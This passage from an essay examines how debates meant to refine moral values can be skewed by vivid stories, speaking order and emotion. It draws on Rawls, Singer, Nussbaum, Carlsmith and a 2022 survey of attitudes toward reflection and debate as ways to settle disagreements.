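A listener with firm moral convictions has one defence against obfuscated arguments. Suppose an advocate presents a long argument that slavery is acceptable, and nobody can find the flaw. Under Rawls's method, the listener may keep their conviction that slavery is wrong and infer that some step must be false. The judge of a physics debate usually has no such conviction. However, a prejudiced person can dismiss a sound argument in the same way. Rawls would set aside a slave owner's judgment that slavery is acceptable, because the owner stands to gain from it. He would not necessarily set aside the same judgment from a neighbour who had grown up with slavery and had nothing at stake.

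### Whether vivid feeling distorts or informs

Ideal reflection might call for more emotion in some cases and less in others. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although the same money would probably save several lives. If Denny pictured those lives more vividly, Denny would give the money away. In another, Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and must cut off a hand to survive. Ernesto can't bear to do it but would choose to after reflecting calmly.

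Philosophers who distrust vivid feelings often cite brain scans that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. Participants considered sacrificing one person to save others from a runaway trolley. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when this meant pushing someone off a footbridge than in similar cases without physical contact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Peter Singer attributes the difference to evolution, since people could already kill by pushing a million years ago but have been able to kill by diverting a trolley for only a century or two. Singer sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has been possible, and he concludes that such intuitions should not be central to moral theory.

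The same reasoning applies to the hospital's choice between Maria's operation and the programme that would save three people later. Evolution may explain why Maria's face moves people, but that is no reason to value the future patients less.

However, an evolutionary origin cannot by itself discredit a feeling. Evolution presumably also shaped people's concern for suffering, on which Singer's own case for charity depends. His argument also requires the claim that whatever triggers the feeling has no moral importance, which is itself a moral judgment. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can therefore treat Singer's argument as one more consideration to weigh. They can exclude the suspect judgments at the start, or include them and revise them later.

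Sentimentalists, such as David Hume and Adam Smith in the eighteenth century, hold that moral judgment depends on feeling. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are themselves judgments about what matters. Grief for a parent, for instance, includes recognizing how important the parent was. On this view, someone who reads that three million children are hungry and feels nothing has not fully understood the figure. The hospital may learn something about a child's death from Maria's story that it would not learn from a statistic.

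But sentimentalists do not trust every feeling. Smith observed that a person who expected to lose a little finger tomorrow would lie awake, yet could sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had destroyed China. He thought people correct this imbalance by imagining how an impartial spectator would see the situation. Nussbaum draws on Smith in *Poetic Justice* (1995), and trusts an emotion as a guide only if it rests on an accurate view of the facts and a concerned onlooker would feel it too.

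Both camps would therefore object to a debate in which only Maria has a name and picture, but they would correct it differently. Singer's argument supports removing these details, so that the listener compares one death with three. A sentimentalist would describe the future patients as fully as Maria. Describing everyone becomes impossible with large numbers, since nobody can picture three million children and only arithmetic can convey the number. Removing the details may leave out facts that matter, such as what Maria's last month would be like.

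### Testing the remedies

Equal time stops one side from winning just by talking longer, but the two sides may not need the same amount of time. Maria's advocate can make the case in two minutes. The other advocate has to explain where the forecast of three lives comes from and why people who are not yet ill should count. If each has ten minutes, Maria's advocate has eight left for further appeals. The listener could instead let each advocate continue until the listener can restate the case in terms that the advocate accepts. This aims at equal understanding, but it needs a patient listener.

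Giving extra help to the side with the harder case can show whether it lost for lack of time or skill. But a capable advocate with enough time may also make a bad position attractive, so a changed verdict shows that the help mattered but not which verdict was right.

Swapping the advocates and the speaking order doesn't remove an advantage that comes from the position being argued. Swapping the order is also difficult in practice, because a person can hear a debate for the first time only once. If they listen again in the reverse order, the first hearing may already have changed their values. Researchers could instead present each order to a different group of similar people. If the groups reached different views, their members would learn that order matters for people like them, but not which order they should have heard.

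A more informative test could have different groups hear the two cases with names and pictures on both sides, on neither side, or on one side only. If Maria wins only when she alone has a picture, the uneven presentation probably decided the result, and both Singer and the sentimentalists would have reason to discard it. If the same side wins every time, vividness is not the explanation. The result is hardest to interpret if Maria wins when both sides have names and pictures and the programme wins when neither does. The presentation is even each time, so the listener has to decide how much weight the feeling deserves.

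Delay lets strong emotions fade, which fits Rawls's advice to set aside judgments made when upset. But it can favour one side, partly because stories stay in memory longer than statistics. It can also favour the side that opposes acting. Irving and Askell recommend inaction as a fallback when an AI system faces unresolved disagreement, because people can usually postpone a dangerous decision and gather more information. In the hospital example, however, Maria will die this month without the operation, so waiting has the same effect on her as deciding against it.

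A listener can check whether a verdict depends on one story by leaving the story out and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does, the story may have had undue influence, or it may have been the only evidence of something important, like the testimony of a single whistleblower. A better test is to replace the story with a similar one. If a listener who chose the operation for Maria would also choose it for another child in the same condition, the decision does not depend on Maria in particular.

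Carlsmith discusses a related test, suggested by Carl Shulman, under which a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. An AI advocate who moved a listener with Maria's story could try to write an equally moving one for the programme. If each story persuades the listener when heard alone, the technique may be persuading them more than the reasons are. Carlsmith points out that this test is not decisive, because people tend to become attached to whatever home town or family they grow up in, and few regard that as manipulation. The test can also miss a manipulative message that works only because of its particular content.

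### Choosing a handicap

If one side of a debate gets extra help, or a handicap, someone has to decide how large it should be. Go players can find a fair handicap by counting how often equally strong players win with each colour, then adjusting the points until each colour wins half the games. This works because neither colour deserves to win more often, whereas a moral position can deserve to win more often than its rival. If advocates for slavery lose 99 debates out of 100, a handicap that let them win 50 would make the debate useless. Whoever sets the handicap therefore seems to need to know already which position deserves to lose, which would make the debate unnecessary.

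The best reply is to correct for specific influences rather than for the overall result. A person may be unsure whether Maria or the programme has the stronger claim, yet certain that speaking second is no reason to favour either. Researchers can measure the effect of speaking order without knowing the right answer, by changing the order and keeping everything else the same. If speaking second adds five percentage points to a side's support, whichever side it is, subtracting five points does not prejudge the dispute. Researchers can measure and correct for the quality of the photographs or the skill of the advocates in the same way.

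Rawls's work suggests a way to choose these corrections fairly. In the thought experiment reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts*, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own wealth or social position. If they knew, a rich person might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a poor person might propose the opposite. Someone about to reflect on their values could likewise choose the corrections before finding out which side the corrections will help.

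A listener who may still be unsure how large a correction to make can try a range. If the same position wins both with no correction and with the largest plausible correction in the other side's favor, the exact size does not matter. If the verdict changes within that range, the debate has not settled the question and gives the listener little reason to change their values.

This reply works only for influences that the person already considers irrelevant. It doesn't help with arguments from loyalty or purity, because the advocates disagree partly about whether these should count. Emotion raises the same difficulty. Carlsmith argues that if there is no independent truth about values, the facts alone cannot determine what counts as a bias. He concludes that no idealised version of a person has authority over them unless they choose to grant it. People can treat these imagined selves as advisers,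 and they could treat the verdict of a carefully corrected debate the same way.

### How people regard reflection

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, supervised by Beth Barnes, surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States on how society should settle moral disagreements. Participants disagreed strongly about particular issues. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, while about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not consider it immoral said they would not change their minds even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of participants thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years.

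Participants agreed much more about procedures. The survey asked whether a good social policy is one that comes from democracy, from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, from thinking for a long time, or from one of four other procedures. On average, participants approved of all seven. They approved more when they imagined a future society of highly educated, intelligent and well-meaning people, and less when the procedure in that society led to the opposite of their own view. Approval was lowest when that view was about abortion, but even then the average stayed positive for every procedure except relying on friends and family.

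Democracy was the most popular method. Thinking for a long time received almost the same approval in the unspecified setting as in the imagined future society. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that people may see long reflection as improving values no matter who does it.

Participants mostly expected each procedure to produce results somewhat closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve of the procedure more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation probably explains only part of the approval. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also warn that people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Their sample was not nationally representative, and they did not ask about AI.

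The questions were also about policy, and a person can accept a law that came from a fair procedure while still believing the law is wrong. The debate in the survey was between well-intentioned experts, whereas a debater in training argues to win. The results suggest that many people would accept a policy that came from reflection or debate, but they do not show whether people would let either change their own values.
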